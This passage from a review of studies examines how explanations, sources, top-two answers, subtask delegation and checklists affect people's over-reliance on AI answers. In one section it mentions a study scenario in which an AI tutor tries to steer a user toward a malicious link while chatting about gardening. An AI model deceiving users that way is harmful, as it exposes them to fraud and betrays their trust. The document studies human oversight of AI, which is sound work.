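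Explanations also take time to read. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 tutors and 48 other adults judged whether tutors' praise for students was effective, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict raised the time per judgment from about 6 seconds to 10 for tutors, and from about 7 to 12 for the others. Written explanations also significantly increased over-reliance and had no significant effect on accuracy. Judgments took about as long when the relevant words in the praise were highlighted instead, but highlighting did not significantly change over-reliance.

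### Sources give people something to check against

A source can show that an answer is wrong even if the answer is fluent and consistent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

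Participants could agree with Theta or choose the other answer. The hit rate is therefore their accuracy when Theta was wrong, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus their accuracy when Theta was right. The discrimination and response bias values in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes, AI right / wrong | d′ | c |
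|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 / 0.89 | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 / 1.05 | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 / 1.39 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 / 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

For sources alone, the calculation is:

d′ = z(0.318) − z(0.266) = −0.473 + 0.625 ≈ 0.15

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

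Explanations mostly raised c, meaning people became more reluctant to reject an answer. Sources mostly raised d′, by about half a unit, and hardly changed c. Sources also added about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 when it was wrong, perhaps because some people stopped to resolve a conflict between the answer and the link.

People were most accurate with both sources and an explanation when Theta was right, but when Theta was wrong, adding the explanation removed most of the benefit of sources. Even with sources alone, people accepted 68% of Theta's wrong answers.

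Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful anyway, so this gap probably overstates the effect of reading a source. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate, whereas an invented or irrelevant citation could make a wrong answer more convincing.

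Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. When Theta's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time if the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 16.7% if it did not (p = 0.002). But almost 70% still agreed with an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions for users.

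### Evidence on the same screen

Showing the evidence on the screen, instead of linking to another site, may solve the problem of people not opening it. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system labeled each claim true or false and showed how certain it was, and participants could click to open the two documents it had used. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

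In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
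| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones was almost identical in the three groups. This null result is not evidence that the explanations did harm. People read less of the evidence when they had an explanation. About 56% opened all of it, compared with 83% of people without an explanation.

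Everyone in the fact-checking experiment had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the d′ of about 1. People in the experiment with Theta barely did better than chance, but their questions were unusually misleading, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. In a pilot of the fact-checking experiment, some participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make people assess the AI's verdict and limited them to five minutes per claim. Someone who has to check a 40-page contract in five minutes may get much less from having the sources on screen.

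### Two possible answers instead of one

Showing people two answers makes them choose between them, rather than accept the one they are given, as they tend to with a single answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people do better than GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered science, long stories, factual research and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The participants were online workers who were not experts in these subjects.

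The researchers first tried using the model's and people's confidence to decide which questions to leave to people. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even choosing perfectly between them would have reached only about 78%. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

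They then gave people two kinds of help on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. One group saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Another group helped with parts of each question, as described below. The table shows how often each group reached the right answer.

| Help | Model's own answer right (46 questions) | Model's own answer wrong (76) | All |
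|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 29.0) and by 5.3 where it was wrong (−2.2 to 12.7). Yuzheng Xu and colleagues interpret this contrast as over-reliance. However, the fact that only one of the gains is significant doesn't show that they differ. The difference between them is:

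(17.4 − 5.3) ± √(11.6² + 7.45²) = 12.1 ± 13.8

This interval includes zero. When the model was wrong, people also did no worse with its help than without it, possibly because its second suggestion was sometimes right. People's use of the suggestions is better evidence of over-reliance. They adopted one 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that two answers are better than one, because no group saw only the model's first choice. Participants seemed to favour the first suggestion and neglect the second, even when the second was correct. Sometimes they rejected a correct suggestion, apparently because they had already formed a strong opinion from their own reading. Any method that makes people answer before they see the model's suggestions carries this risk.

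Asking several people gave part of the same benefit. A majority vote of three people without help was right on 35.2% of the questions, compared with 38.5% for three people who had seen the top two answers.

### Splitting a question into parts

Delegating subtasks is meant to direct people's effort to the parts of a question that are hard for the model. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them all, and sent people the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, for help. Because the model then combined all the answers into a final one, the figures for delegation measure what people and the model achieved together.

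Delegation did not improve accuracy overall. Accuracy with delegation was 26.3%, slightly below the 28.4% that people achieved without help and well below the 37.7% that the model achieved alone. Results varied widely by subject, though the samples were very small. By majority vote, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on questions that required several facts from the web and fell from 50% to 8% on difficult science questions.

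Accuracy also rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories, but people contributed little to that gain. The model referred only 0.5% of the parts to them, and its accuracy without their help was also 62.5%.

Delegation got none of the 17 deception questions right, although they had yes-or-no answers and guessing should have got about half of them. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split the question about this conversation into ten parts about weeds, plants and cats, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The model was evidently no longer working on the original question.

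On the 105 questions about other subjects, majority votes were right 36 times with delegation and 34 times without help. Delegation's overall shortfall therefore comes from the 17 deception questions.

The paper suggests that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because participants answered the parts without seeing the model's answers. But it also describes a screen that showed the model's proposed answer with each part. The lack of gain when the model was right is weak evidence of independent judgment, since the method may simply not have worked.

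### Checklists

A checklist names the faults to look for, so people have less to remember. Checklists are also cheap, and teachers of critical appraisal have long used them. The half-day workshop in south-west England taught one, but it did not clearly improve participants' ability to appraise a review's methods.

Emails reminding peer reviewers of a reporting checklist also had little or no effect, but an email is a weak form of help because it may arrive when the reviewer is not looking at the paper. A checklist built into the form that reviewers have to fill in might work better, though people can still tick "checked the dose" without looking the dose up. Skitka's flight simulator showed the word "Verify" beside every directive, which was a one-item checklist, and it made no difference.

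A checklist for diagnosis might list diseases that doctors often miss. Much like showing a model's top two answers, it could help only if it included the right disease and the doctor could recognize it. A checklist can also direct attention away from a fault it omits, as happened when GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening and none about the malicious link. People who write checklists for AI output should therefore start from the decision the checker has to make, not the subject of the output.

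### Whether people keep using the help

Scaffolds may work in an hour-long experiment but fail on the job because people ignore or resent them. Click rates on source links support this objection. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. In the online experiment, people clicked on the links beside Theta's answers only 26% of the time, perhaps because people check more when someone is watching.

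One partial answer, suggested by the documents in the fact-checking experiment, is to make checking so easy that people don't mind doing it. Another is to make it compulsory. Ghosh and colleagues required people to examine the assumptions behind only one step of each plan, and on average they examined several. But the participants were paid, the prompts were new to them, and good feedback could earn a bonus. An employee seeing the same prompt for the two-hundredth time may click any option that dismisses it.

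Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked with the assumptions prompt, with the what-if prompt and without a prompt. One called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful", but ten said they would want at least one of the prompts in everyday tools. Five chose the assumptions prompt, three the what-if prompt and two both.

Participants in the main experiment rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. This fits the prediction that self-reports are a poor measure of skill. An employer who chose prompts by asking staff which they liked could easily pick ineffective ones.

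### What happens when the help is removed

Scaffolds might also improve checking only while they are present. The experiment with Theta offers some direct evidence, because every participant saw answers both with and without sources, in random order. When Theta was wrong, participants were right about 27% of the time with sources and 20% of the time without them, averaged over answers with and without explanations. Any habit they picked up from seeing sources was evidently not enough to replace the sources.

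That is unsurprising, since a source contains information that people can't supply themselves. Prompts are different, because someone who has often had to name the assumptions behind a plan could start doing it unprompted. Ghosh and colleagues did not test this, though they could have given everyone a final task without a prompt and compared the groups.

How much people need to be able to check AI output unaided depends on who controls the software. A hospital that can keep sources on its doctors' screens doesn't need the doctors to check as well without them. But people who use one tool at work and another at home can't take the first tool's aids with them, and an auditor may have to examine a system that has none.

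### Training and scaffolds together

If training and scaffolds each improve checking, an employer would want to know whether using both is worth the cost. The benefits might add up, since a course could teach people to judge a source while the software makes sure they see it. They might also overlap, since a prompt to check assumptions may add little for someone who has already learned to do so in a course.

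Testing whether a scaffold helps as much without training requires four groups: one with neither, one with training alone, one with a scaffold alone, and one with both. Most of the experiments above lack at least one of these groups. Chen and colleagues taught all their participants about effective praise before comparing explanations, and Qazi's team tested its cues about a chatbot's accuracy only on trained physicians. These designs can show whether a scaffold helps trained people, but not whether it would have helped them as much without the training.

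Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment varied both training and help at the moment of checking, but the help, which was the word "Verify", had no effect. The experiment therefore can't show how training would combine with help that works.

There are hints that the benefits of combining different kinds of help may be less than the sum of their separate benefits. In low- and middle-income countries, training improved health workers' practice less when they already had other support. Two prompts together were no better than the assumptions prompt alone, and adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of sources when Theta was wrong. However, none of these comparisons involved AI literacy training.

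A trial would have to be fairly large to settle the question. Suppose that people catch 40% of wrong outputs with neither kind of help, 50% after training and 55% with a scaffold. If the gains added up, people with both would catch 65%, and if training added nothing to the scaffold they would catch 55%. The number of wrong outputs each group would have to check for an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point shortfall is:

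7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 772

If each person checks ten wrong outputs, plus some right ones to measure how well they can tell the two apart, the trial would need about 77 people in each group, or a little over 300 in total. It would need more if each person's answers tend to be alike. The experiment with Theta had about as many participants, so the trial would be feasible, at least online.
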